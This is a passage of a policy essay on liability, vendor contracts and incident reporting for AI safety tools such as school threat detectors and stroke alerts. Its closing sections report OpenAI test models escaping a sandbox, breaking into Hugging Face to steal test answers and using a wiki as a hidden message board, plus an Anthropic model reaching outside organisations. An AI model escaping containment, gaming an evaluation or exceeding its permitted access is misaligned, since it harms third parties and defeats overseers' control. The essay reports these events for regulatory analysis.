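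Socialists and Greens wanted new legislation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked why AI companies should escape the liability that other manufacturers face. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that her opponents were living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind. She also argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

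Van Sparrentak's comparison with the charger supports the product liability directive more than a new law, because the directive will cover AI software as a product within weeks of the debate. Her demand that liability also cover testing and development addresses a gap, since a company can defend itself under Article 11 by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, says several members of the Parliament worry that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when companies' experiments cause harm. Businesses can't claim their own losses under the directive.

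Reviving the 2022 text would do little for Lina in the third case. Its preamble excluded cases where a system only informs a person whose own decision then causes the harm, on the ground that causation is no harder to prove than without AI. That reasoning fits an ignored alert quite well. Lina needs to find out who read the message and when, so a replacement would help her only if it required schools and other deployers to disclose how they handled alerts.

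### The Nashville lawsuit

Product liability law in the United States is mostly state law. Claimants usually allege a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. Courts still disagree about when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

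Antonyous Henin's suit in Tennessee, covered in NewsChannel 5's *Antioch High shooting survivor sues AI gun detection companies*, involves a detection tool and its installer. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old girl and seriously injuring Henin. The school used Omnilert's gun detection, the product later involved at Kenwood, but it did not flag the shooter's handgun.

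Henin's claims against Omnilert are for product liability, negligent misrepresentation and breaches of Tennessee's consumer protection law. His claim against System Integrations, Inc. is for negligence in installing, configuring, testing and maintaining the system. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that his complaint quotes marketing phrases such as "unparalleled reliability". He also alleges that Omnilert added warnings about false alerts only after the shooting. Those warnings have limited relevance to his injury, because the system raised no alert. He is helped more by his allegation, reported by NDTV, that the system had known limits related to lighting and camera placement.

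Omnilert blames the school district's decision about which cameras would run the software. According to WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company also says that the same camera raised an alert when police officers drew their guns afterwards, and takes this as proof that the system was "fully functional". Henin's lawyers could reply that a camera able to see the officers' guns should have seen the attacker's. Without the footage, it is impossible to know whether the attacker ever held his gun in the camera's view.

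Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) suggests that failure to warn may be the most important claim. Even if the software worked as designed, Omnilert could be liable for selling it without telling schools about its blind spots. If Omnilert did tell them, more of the blame would shift to whoever chose the cameras. An installer that followed the district's written plan for the cameras has a better defence than one that recommended the plan, though a basic test with a dummy gun might have revealed the problem in either case.

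Under the EU directive, the district's choice would not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defect. Tennessee generally divides liability by fault, so any share of fault that Omnilert shifts to the district could reduce what Henin recovers from the company.

### The vendor as agent

Another American theory avoids the question of defects. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that the rejections often arrived within minutes. Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, arguing that federal discrimination law applied to it because it was their *agent*, meaning that it acted on their behalf.

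In 2024, a federal court in California found discrimination claims against Workday over its AI hiring software plausible enough to proceed. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, and that the court relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself. In 2025, the court preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action over age discrimination, according to HR Dive.

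Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from policies that unintentionally disadvantage older people. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that the judge largely refused to dismiss the amended claims in mid-2026. Lawyers at Duane Morris describe that ruling as mainly procedural, addressing the claims' connection to California and how far the plaintiff, Mobley, could expand his complaint. No court has yet found Workday liable.

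The theory fits a monitoring vendor better when the vendor has taken over more of the school's work. A vendor that forwards every alert leaves the decision to the school, so it has taken over little. Gaggle, which may ask the police to check on a child when nobody at the school answers, has taken over more. So has Omnilert when its reviewers discard an image before the district sees it. But Mobley's argument relies on discrimination statutes that apply to employers' agents. A student injured after a missed alert would need a separate legal basis, such as negligent undertaking. The agency theory could be more useful to students who say a tool flags them more often because of their race, a harm the European directive leaves out.

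### Bills in Congress

Two Senate bills from 2025 would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin (D) and Josh Hawley (R), would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A deployer that reads a correct alert and does nothing has done neither, so Lina's third case would fall outside this law too, and she would have to rely on state negligence law.

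The RISE Act, proposed by the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, provided the developers publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The bill's premise is that a well-informed professional can catch the software's mistakes. That is reasonable for a radiologist who looks at the same scan as the software, but much less so when the software misses a danger and the professional gets no alert.

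Both bills went to committee when their sponsors introduced them. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses.

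## What contracts say about alerts, and what they could say

Contracts usually determine which company bears the loss after an injured person has collected damages. They could also specify who answers an alert, whom to call at night and how long each person has to respond. The standard terms of model providers and school monitoring companies define precisely who bears the loss but are much vaguer about how to handle alerts.

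### Model providers' terms

In Mrs Hale's case, the model provider's customer is the integrator. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and require it to decide where a person should review the model's output. OpenAI's standard business agreement, effective 31 May 2025, also makes the customer responsible for its end users. OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend a user who breaks the rules or creates a credible risk of harm. If the customer is slow to act, OpenAI may suspend the user directly.

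These terms allow the providers to act but do not oblige them to. Neither agreement requires the provider to tell a customer that one of its users seems to be in danger. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, an organisation's ChatGPT Enterprise administrators may be able to read what their colleagues typed, so they could check an alert without asking OpenAI for the text.

The confidentiality clauses could even discourage a warning. Anthropic treats whatever a customer's users type as the customer's confidential information. It may share this with its own staff, agents and advisers, or with others when the law requires it. Read literally, the clause lets Anthropic tell the integrator about Mrs Hale's numb arm, but not the home-care agency or an ambulance crew. A court would be unlikely to punish a company for calling an ambulance, but an employee on a night shift may still hesitate to take the legal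 risk.

OpenAI's agreement has a narrow exception for protecting third parties from harm. It covers content that breaks OpenAI's restrictions, and OpenAI may share information about that content only after suspending or terminating the customer. The exception might cover a user who threatens somebody, but not a woman who describes stroke symptoms, because she has broken no rule.

### Monitoring companies' terms

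The agency's contract with its safety vendor would look more like a school's contract with Gaggle. Gaggle's *Contract for Services* with Perris Union High School District in California set a price of $53,685 to monitor 12,100 students' email and files in 2024–25, or about $4.44 per student. The district had to name three emergency contacts before monitoring could start. It was responsible for reviewing everything Gaggle sent and for taking all reasonable precautions to protect students.

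Gaggle did not promise to detect every danger, which is fair because no classifier can. But the district also had to acknowledge that the services were "not designed or intended for use in mission-critical environments requiring fail-safe performance". Schools buy this product partly to learn when a child is suicidal, and few uses are more critical. The wording may come from a general software contract that nobody adapted.

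By October 2025, Gaggle's agreement still required schools to supply emergency contact information but no longer specified three people. Gaggle's *Service Level Agreement* (2026), dated 17 November, also warns that Gaggle doesn't guarantee "immediate intervention or real-time response", and that a timely response depends on the school having reachable contacts and staff available to act. Neither warning appears in Gaggle's *Service Level Agreement* (2025).

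The 2026 agreement still lists "real-time alerts" among the services a school may buy. The two statements are consistent if Gaggle promises to send the alert quickly and leaves it to the school to respond quickly. A head teacher who reads only the list of services could easily miss the difference.

How Gaggle responds to an alert at night depends partly on which service the school has bought. Under its After Hours service, Gaggle "will" alert designated local authorities about a serious case and "may" contact parents. But Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes direct contact with the police as a last resort. The two passages may describe different services, or the designated authorities may not always be the police. A school should find out which explanation is correct before a serious case arises.

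In an undated copy of its response guide for schools, Gaggle says it telephones about serious cases and that somebody must ring back to confirm they are handling the situation. This acknowledgement requirement would have helped Mrs Hale. But the 2026 agreement sets no deadline for the return call, and Gaggle can change the guide at any time. The agreement's deadlines concern the software. Gaggle guarantees 99.5% availability, apart from maintenance and emergencies, and commits to responding to critical technical problems within six hours.

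GoGuardian, another school monitoring company, has used stronger disclaimers. Under its *Liminex Products Terms of Service and End User License Agreement* (2021), since updated, the school gave up any claim over a student's death or injury and agreed to indemnify GoGuardian if it was drawn into a dispute about one. The company also did not promise that its products would detect or stop a suicide.

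It is hard to say how typical these terms are. The contract-rating company TermScout reported in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, but there seems to be no comparable count of contracts that name a person to answer alerts.

### Who pays in the end

Suppose a deployer pays a safety vendor $200,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. The vendor carelessly fails to send an alert, someone is badly hurt, and a court orders the deployer to pay her $3,000,000. The deployer can recover at most $200,000 from the vendor, so it must pay at least $2,800,000 itself. The cap in the Perris contract would cover less than 2% of the same judgment.

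The injured person could sue the vendor instead. The cap doesn't limit what she can collect, because she never agreed to it. But if the deployer has promised to indemnify the vendor against such claims, the vendor can recover the full amount from the deployer. The table doesn't account for any sharing of fault under negligence law.

| Whom she sues | Contract term that matters | Vendor's final loss | Deployer's final loss |
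|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Cap on the vendor's liability | $200,000 | $2,800,000 |
| The vendor | None | $3,000,000 | $0 |
| The vendor | Deployer's indemnity | $0 | $3,000,000 |

All three companies whose money terms appear below require an indemnity from the customer.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (2025) | Gaggle (Perris contract) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most it owes the customer in ordinary cases | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees | The fees paid |
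| Outside claims it covers for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
| Outside claims the customer covers for it | Claims related to users' inputs or to forbidden uses | Claims related to the customer's app or content, or to forbidden uses | Any claim connected with the customer's use of the service |
| Main exceptions to the customer's promise | The provider's wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract | None listed | Gaggle's gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of contract |

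Neither provider's cap applies to indemnities. If Mrs Hale sued the model provider, the integrator might therefore owe the provider an unlimited sum, while the provider would owe the integrator no more than a year's fees for its own carelessness. A lawsuit about how the provider handled her message is arguably "related to" a user's input. The integrator would reply that the claim was about the provider's conduct, so whether it owed the indemnity would depend on what "related to" means.

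OpenAI has replaced its 2025 agreement, but the version dated 1 January 2026 has the same twelve-month cap, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

### Limits on what a contract can do

The vendor and the agency can't waive Mrs Hale's right to sue, because she is not a party to their contract. GoGuardian wrote its 2021 waiver to cover students, families and estates as far as the law allowed, but the law probably doesn't allow much when a student never agreed to the waiver. Companies can, however, stop an outsider from enforcing the promises they make to each other. OpenAI's agreement, for example, has a clause that denies rights to any third party. If the agency's contract had such a clause and also promised an answer to every alert within five minutes, Mrs Hale couldn't sue for breach of that promise, though her lawyers could cite it as evidence in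 a negligence claim.

Many courts also refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence, as New York's highest court did in the case of the ignored fire alarm. In a California case, a girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city's summer camp after the counsellor assigned to watch her looked away. Her mother had signed a release, but the Supreme Court of California held in 2007 that such a release generally can't cover gross negligence.

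OpenAI's 2025 liability cap has an exception for gross negligence, while Anthropic's does not. But Anthropic's cap applies only as far as the law permits, and California law governs the agreement for most customers outside Europe. A customer that could prove gross negligence might therefore recover more than either cap allows, though it would have a much clearer argument against OpenAI's cap.

An indemnity also protects only as far as the company that gave it can pay. A vendor that sells to small organisations therefore has more reason to check their insurance than to write a longer indemnity.

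### Cutting off the customer

A provider's strongest contractual remedy is to stop serving a customer. In November 2025, the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund reported on Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the toy maker FoloToy had built on an OpenAI model. In PIRG's tests, the bear explained where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual fetishes. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy took its toys off sale, reviewed their safety itself and began selling the bear again later that month.

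The suspension was a fast response to a dangerous product, and it could affect bears that families already owned as well as those in shops. But PIRG found the problem by buying the toy and talking to it. OpenAI had no direct way to warn parents, because it presumably didn't have their names. FoloToy then did its own review before returning the toy to sale, so the announcement that the toy was safe came from the company whose testing had failed.

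Suspension also affects users who broke no rule, and it could switch off Mrs Hale's monitoring along with her assistant. In its terms, Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension, and it excludes liability for the consequences. OpenAI's 2025 agreement adds that the company will try to keep an emergency suspension narrow. An integrator of safety products should ask for more, such as a separate account for its emergency classifier, so that the provider can shut down the chat assistant and leave the alerts running. Providers would object if someone could abuse that account too, but a scammer could do little with a classifier that returns only a score.

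### Lessons from cloud computing

Cloud companies had to divide responsibility for security with their customers long before chatbots. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, and its customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud. Microsoft publishes a table showing who is responsible for things like physical servers, operating systems, user accounts and data. Microsoft always looks after the servers in its data centres, and the customer always looks after its own data. Responsibility for the operating system depends on whether the customer rents a virtual machine or a finished application.

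A similar table would probably have helped Mrs Hale, because someone would have had to fill in the row for reading alerts at night. The integrator could attach one to every sale at almost no cost.

But two companies can look after a server and a password separately and at the same time, whereas an alert passes from one person to the next. The table therefore also needs deadlines and an instruction for when somebody doesn't answer. A care agency also has less incentive to do its part, because most of the damage from its neglect falls on a client who has never seen the table, while a company that neglects its part of cloud security usually suffers much of the damage itself.

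### Terms for answering an alert

The agency and its safety vendor could agree on a schedule for urgent medical alerts. Applied to Mrs Hale's message, it might look like this:

| Time | What happens if nobody has acknowledged the alert |
|---|---|
| 11:11 p.m. | The software rings the on-call carer |
| 11:16 p.m. | The software rings the agency's duty manager |
| 11:21 p.m. | The vendor's staff telephone Mrs Hale |
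| 11:23 p.m. | If she doesn't answer, or still has symptoms, they call an ambulance |

Help would have been on its way to her within about 15 minutes. Each line depends on a different contract term, and someone has a reason to oppose each term.

The *named responder* is the carer in the first line. Agency managers may resist naming one because they would have to pay someone to be on call, and carers may fear that they are being named so that they can be blamed. The contract should therefore name a post with paid hours and the authority to act, and the agency should keep that post filled whenever the monitoring runs.

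A name can also go out of date, as the former counsellor's allegedly did in the *Emma* case. Gaggle's terms require the school to update its contacts, but this fails if staff forget. A monthly test alert would be more reliable. If the responder didn't acknowledge it, the vendor would tell the head teacher the next day. Vendors might dislike this because they would have written proof that a customer wasn't paying attention and would then have to act on it.

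A contract that names one responder should also keep others from acting alone. To prevent another Kenwood, it could require the vendor to label all other recipients' copies of the alert "for information only".

An *acknowledgement deadline* helps when an alert goes unseen but does little when somebody sees it and fails to act. The deputy head in the invented Vilnius school could have tapped "received" on Monday and still left Lina unprotected on Thursday. He should also have to record a decision, even if it is only "spoke to the boy, no further action". Schools and hospitals would object to the extra typing, reasonably so if the vendor sends them hundreds of alerts a week. The deadline should therefore apply only to the most urgent category, and the vendor should report how many of those alerts turn out to be false. Otherwise the vendor could avoid blame by marking everything urgent.

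The choice of *fallback contact* depends largely on cost. At $25 an hour, keeping one person on duty around the clock costs $219,000 a year, about four times what Gaggle charged Perris for the whole service. A vendor with 1,500 school districts could keep ten people on duty around the clock for about $1,460 per district. The vendor is the cheaper fallback, but its staff know much less about the child. They should have phone numbers for a parent or relative as well as the police.

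### Permission to act

Before the vendor's staff can call an ambulance, they need *authority to act*, including permission to pass on Mrs Hale's name and address. Vendors may refuse this authority because accepting it can create a duty to use it. Customers may refuse to give it because they don't want a stranger sending police to a family's home. Both concerns are reasonable, so the authority should depend on the type of danger. A mistaken ambulance call for a possible stroke wastes a crew's time and frightens an elderly woman. A mistaken report of a gun can lead to an incident like the one at Kenwood, so the vendor should have to either reach a trained person at the school or tell the dispatcher plainly that nobody has confirmed the alert.

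*Protection for good-faith action* would make the vendor's staff less afraid of making that call. The agency could promise not to sue the vendor or cancel the contract over a false alarm if the staff had followed the agreed steps. Gaggle's customers already give it much wider protection, because their indemnity can apply even when Gaggle was careless, as long as it was not grossly negligent. A better clause would protect honest attempts to help and leave the vendor responsible for doing nothing. People harmed by false alarms, such as Taki Allen, have the most reason to object. The agency's promise can't prevent him from suing, but it makes the vendor more willing to take risks with people like him, so the protection should not apply if the vendor skips a required check.

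These terms bind only the companies that sign them, and the model provider usually has no contract with the deployer. *Duties passed down the chain* would connect the two. The provider's terms would require the integrator to forward any urgent safety alert within minutes, and the integrator's contract would require the deployer to answer it. Anthropic already requires customers to warn their users that the model's factual claims may be false, so it could also require them to pass on a warning that a user is in danger.

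Integrators would resist because they would need their own night staff or software that forwards alerts automatically. Providers would worry that setting the duty implied they had agreed to look for emergencies. The AI Act requires some written agreements between suppliers, but these concern information and technical help with compliance. The European Commission has also published model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, last updated in March 2025. They cover record-keeping and human oversight but leave liability to the rest of the contract. A city could annex the alert schedule to these clauses and make it a condition of purchase, but a home-care agency with thirty clients doesn't have the bargaining power to do that.

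### Evidence and money

*Preserved logs* would help settle disputes like the one over what Kenwood's principal did before she contacted the resource officer. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the company deletes a customer's content within thirty days of the contract ending, with some exceptions. Gaggle's Perris contract requires the district to bring any claim within a year. A useful clause would make each party keep a record of the time of each alert, who received it, whether they acknowledged it and what they decided, for at least as long as an injured person can sue.

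Privacy advocates could fairly object to keeping years of children's messages. The parties can address most of that objection by keeping the times and names and deleting the text, unless someone is hurt or asks them to preserve it. Lawyers on both sides may still object, since a record that helps one company's defense can often be used as evidence against another.

Vendors would fight hardest over *exceptions to the cap*. In the example with the $200,000 fee, a special cap of $2,000,000 for failing to deliver an urgent alert would reduce the deployer's share from $2,800,000 to $1,000,000. If one customer in a thousand had such a case each year, the vendor's expected cost per customer would rise from $200 to $2,000, an increase of about 1% of the fee. For a contract as small as Perris's, the increase would be nearly 4% of the fee.

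That looks affordable, and providers already accept uncapped liability for copyright claims because large customers insist on it. But a faulty update could make the same software miss threats at every school on the same day, and a vendor that could afford one or two judgments a year might go bankrupt if it faced fifty. A total limit across all customers would make the promise easier to insure, but victims of the worst failure would be the least likely to be paid in full.

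### What insurers require and exclude

Insurers influence these contracts, though they are rarely named in them. In the Perris contract, Gaggle explained that its indemnity was "a requirement of our insurance carriers and legal team". If that is accurate, Gaggle's sales staff can't agree to remove the clause without the insurer's approval. The 2026 agreement requires Gaggle to maintain professional liability cover.

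The customer should check its liability insurance before it signs. Many liability policies exclude or restrict cover for obligations that an organisation has taken on only by contract. A school district could therefore promise to pay Gaggle's legal bills and then find that its insurer won't cover them, even though the insurer would have covered a lawsuit against the district for the same incident.

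Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability that applies to any use of AI. Verisk's wording concerns systems that create content, so it probably applies to a chatbot but may not apply to a classifier that only sorts messages. Some companies sell both. Gaggle, for example, also offers students an AI companion, ReachOut AI, with counsellors overseeing the conversations.

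Other insurers now sell cover for AI failures. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering it in 2025, through a company called Armilla, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy might pay if an update made a stroke detector less accurate. It would be less useful to Mrs Hale's agency, because its detector worked perfectly.

An insurer that covered the agency's own negligence would have more reason to care whether anyone monitors the inbox. Cyber insurers already ask applicants how they monitor security alerts, and some ask whether they do so around the clock. A care insurer could ask the same about medical alerts and charge more if the answer was no. It might be the first to ask small agencies who checks alerts on a Friday night, though they would complain about the premium.

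## Who must report an incident, and to whom

A contract can require companies to tell each other about a failure, but usually only reporting laws require them to tell a public authority. An authority that learns of a faulty stroke detector can order the vendor to fix it and can warn other customers. These steps could protect future patients, but they would come too late for Mrs Hale, who needed an ambulance the same night, because the shortest reporting deadline under the European Union's AI Act is two days.

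According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Several American states have since passed their own laws.

### The AI Act's chain of duties

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If Mrs Hale lived in the EU, the integrator would be the provider of her chat app, and the safety vendor would be the provider of the monitoring software.

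Most of the reporting chain covers only high-risk systems, and many monitoring tools may not qualify. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and identifying people remotely by their biometric data. Software that scans pupils' messages for threats isn't clearly among them. A stroke detector is more likely to qualify, because the Act also covers emergency triage of patients and many medical devices. For systems that do qualify, four articles assign the duties.

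| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | The provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing on the information, access and technical help the provider needs to comply |
| 26 | The deployer | Put competent people with enough authority in charge of oversight, monitor the system, pass on serious incidents, and suspend use if the system seems dangerous |
| 72 | The provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, including data from deployers |
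| 73 | The provider | Report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened, and investigate them |

A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms listed in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026): death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it, but 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or breaks EU law across several countries.

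Suppose the boy in Vilnius attacks Lina in 2028 after the school's detection tool missed his message, and the tool counts as high-risk. The school must immediately tell the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the Lithuanian authority. The vendor must report within 15 days and investigate. It must tell the authority before altering the tool in any way that could hide the cause.

Article 26 also applies before anyone is hurt. A deployer that has reason to think normal use of a system endangers people must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and must stop using the system. Stopping works well for a program that rejects job applicants unfairly, but it can leave people less safe when the system is a safety tool. An agency that discovers its detector misses one stroke in three would have to switch it off, and would then detect no strokes unless it had staff to check on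 clients some other way.

### When the provider doesn't answer

If a deployer cannot reach the provider, the Act makes the deployer responsible for the provider's reporting duties. It doesn't specify how long the deployer has to keep trying. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* proposes that a deployer should tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident, and should take over the reporting duties if the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

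The Commission released this guidance on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. Its web page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025), still describes the document as a draft, so the 24-hour limit is best treated as a proposal. The text is also unfinished, with only a placeholder after the 24-hour rule for the list of situations in which a provider counts as unreachable.

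A deployer that took over the reporting duties would find some of them hard to perform. A school can say when an alert arrived and who opened it, but it can't find out why a model misread a sentence. It could at least send an incomplete first report, which the Act allows. The two-day deadline for critical infrastructure could also be tight. The draft seems to count it from when the deployer itself became aware of the incident, so a power company that waited 24 hours for an answer would have used half of it.

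### What applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of this chain shortly before it was due to take effect. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

| Duties | Applicable from |
|---|---|
| Articles 25 and 26, for listed uses such as education and employment | 2 December 2027 |
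| Articles 25 and 26, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | Probably no effect before the same dates |
| Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | Already apply |

The dates for Articles 72 and 73 have to be inferred. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 25 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, but they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is postponed. Hennis also concludes that the high-risk rules do not yet apply. Machinery will be handled separately. The Commission must copy the reporting duties into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and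 3*.

In December 2026, a European school or care agency probably has no duty under the AI Act to report an incident to anyone, although other laws, such as those on medical devices, may require a report.

### The most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose *systemic risk* under the Act, such as the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

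A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, defines "undue delay" with specific deadlines. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, lists them as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The provider must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The provider must also include a root cause analysis and keep its records for at least five years.

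The Code also requires each provider to say who inside the company owns a risk, who monitors it, who oversees it and who checks that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes these four roles. Mrs Hale's agency had no such roles for its inbox. But the Code applies only inside the provider's organisation, so it wouldn't help when an alert has to reach another organisation.

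### Ignored alerts, near misses and outside vendors

These rules cover a missed danger fairly well. The table tests them on three harder situations.

| Rule | An alert that somebody ignored | A near miss | A safety vendor that is neither provider nor deployer of the failing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 25 | Only if the written agreement covers it | Only if the written agreement covers it | Covered if it supplies the provider |
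| Article 26 | May breach the oversight duty; a duty to report is doubtful | Covered if the system itself seems dangerous | Not covered |
| Article 72 | Possibly, as performance data | Possibly, as performance data | No duty, though the provider may ask for its data |
| Article 73 | Probably not | No | No |
| Article 55 and the Code | Only if the model contributed to serious harm | The provider tracks it, and may describe it in a report on a serious incident | No |

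Suppose the tool in Vilnius flags the boy's message correctly, and the deputy head ignores it. The Commission's draft says reporting should be limited to incidents not due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". Ignoring a clear warning looks like such an error, so the incident might not have to be reported. Lina's lawyers could argue that after 200 unopened alerts, ignoring another was not unexpected, but the school and the vendor would both prefer the first reading.

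If the tool had instead missed the message, the vendor would have to report it, because the draft counts misclassifications as incidents. Regulators would therefore hear about detectors that fail but little about customers who don't read their alerts. They might conclude that schools need better software when the schools need someone on duty to read the alerts.

The EU's medical device rules are broader because, as the draft notes, they count a user's error as an incident if the device's design contributed to it. If a monitoring tool were a medical device, missing a cancellation notice as easy to overlook as Kenwood's could count as an incident. The AI Act leaves most reporting about medical devices to those rules and itself requires reports about them only for breaches of fundamental rights.

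Most false alarms also go unreported. The draft requires breaches of fundamental rights to be reported only when they occur on a large scale, such as when a biometric system often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. If a bag of crisps triggered a false alarm and police handcuffed a pupil, nobody would have to tell the regulator unless the pupil suffered serious physical or psychological harm.

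A near miss can look almost identical to a disaster until the last moment, as with the alert about Emma that allegedly went to a former counsellor. A regulator would want to know about it, because other schools probably have outdated addresses too. But according to the draft, the Act requires reports only of serious incidents. Article 26 wouldn't clearly apply either, since the danger came from the school's settings, not the software.

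The last column matters when one company monitors another's product. Mrs Hale's safety vendor is the provider of its own detector, but not of the chat assistant. If its staff notice the assistant giving clients wrong advice about missed pills, the Act doesn't require them to tell anyone. A vendor that supplies the integrator could agree to report such problems in the written agreement under Article 25. A vendor that the agency hired separately would have no such agreement, although it might be the only company that had noticed the problem.

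### OpenAI's report to the European Commission

In the first big test of the European rules, AI models that one company was testing attacked another company. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could exploit security flaws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that researchers had turned off the usual safeguards and confined the models to a *sandbox*, a computing environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test answers.

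Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company could tell an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model was behind it. OpenAI could have switched the agents off, but for several days it didn't know they had escaped. It says it learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

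| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents use a German-language wiki as a message board; others allegedly target RubyGems, an online registry of software |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the wiki incident, after Reuters reported it |
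| 7 September | The Commission says it has received an incident report from OpenAI |
| 14 October | News breaks that the AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information |

The Commission may have known about the Hugging Face attack before the public did. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an article of unclear origin, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. In Anthropic's incident, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

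It took longer to establish what OpenAI had formally reported. The wiki incident involved about 18,000 messages on a site for programmers, according to an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). A Commission spokesperson discussing the wiki said that OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to the Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), Hennis took this to mean that the report was about the wiki.

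Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face hack but not of the wiki or RubyGems incidents. This is probably right, since Euractiv distinguishes between the three incidents and had the Commission's confirmation about RubyGems. Independent security researchers had revealed the RubyGems incident. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

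The date of the Hugging Face report is not public, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the wiki incident doesn't clearly fit any of the Code's categories. It was neither a clear security breach nor a serious harm. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks without telling the public.

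### Did OpenAI owe a report?

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the hack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and he reads Article 55 as applying only to models already on the market. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, replies that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also consider the hack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

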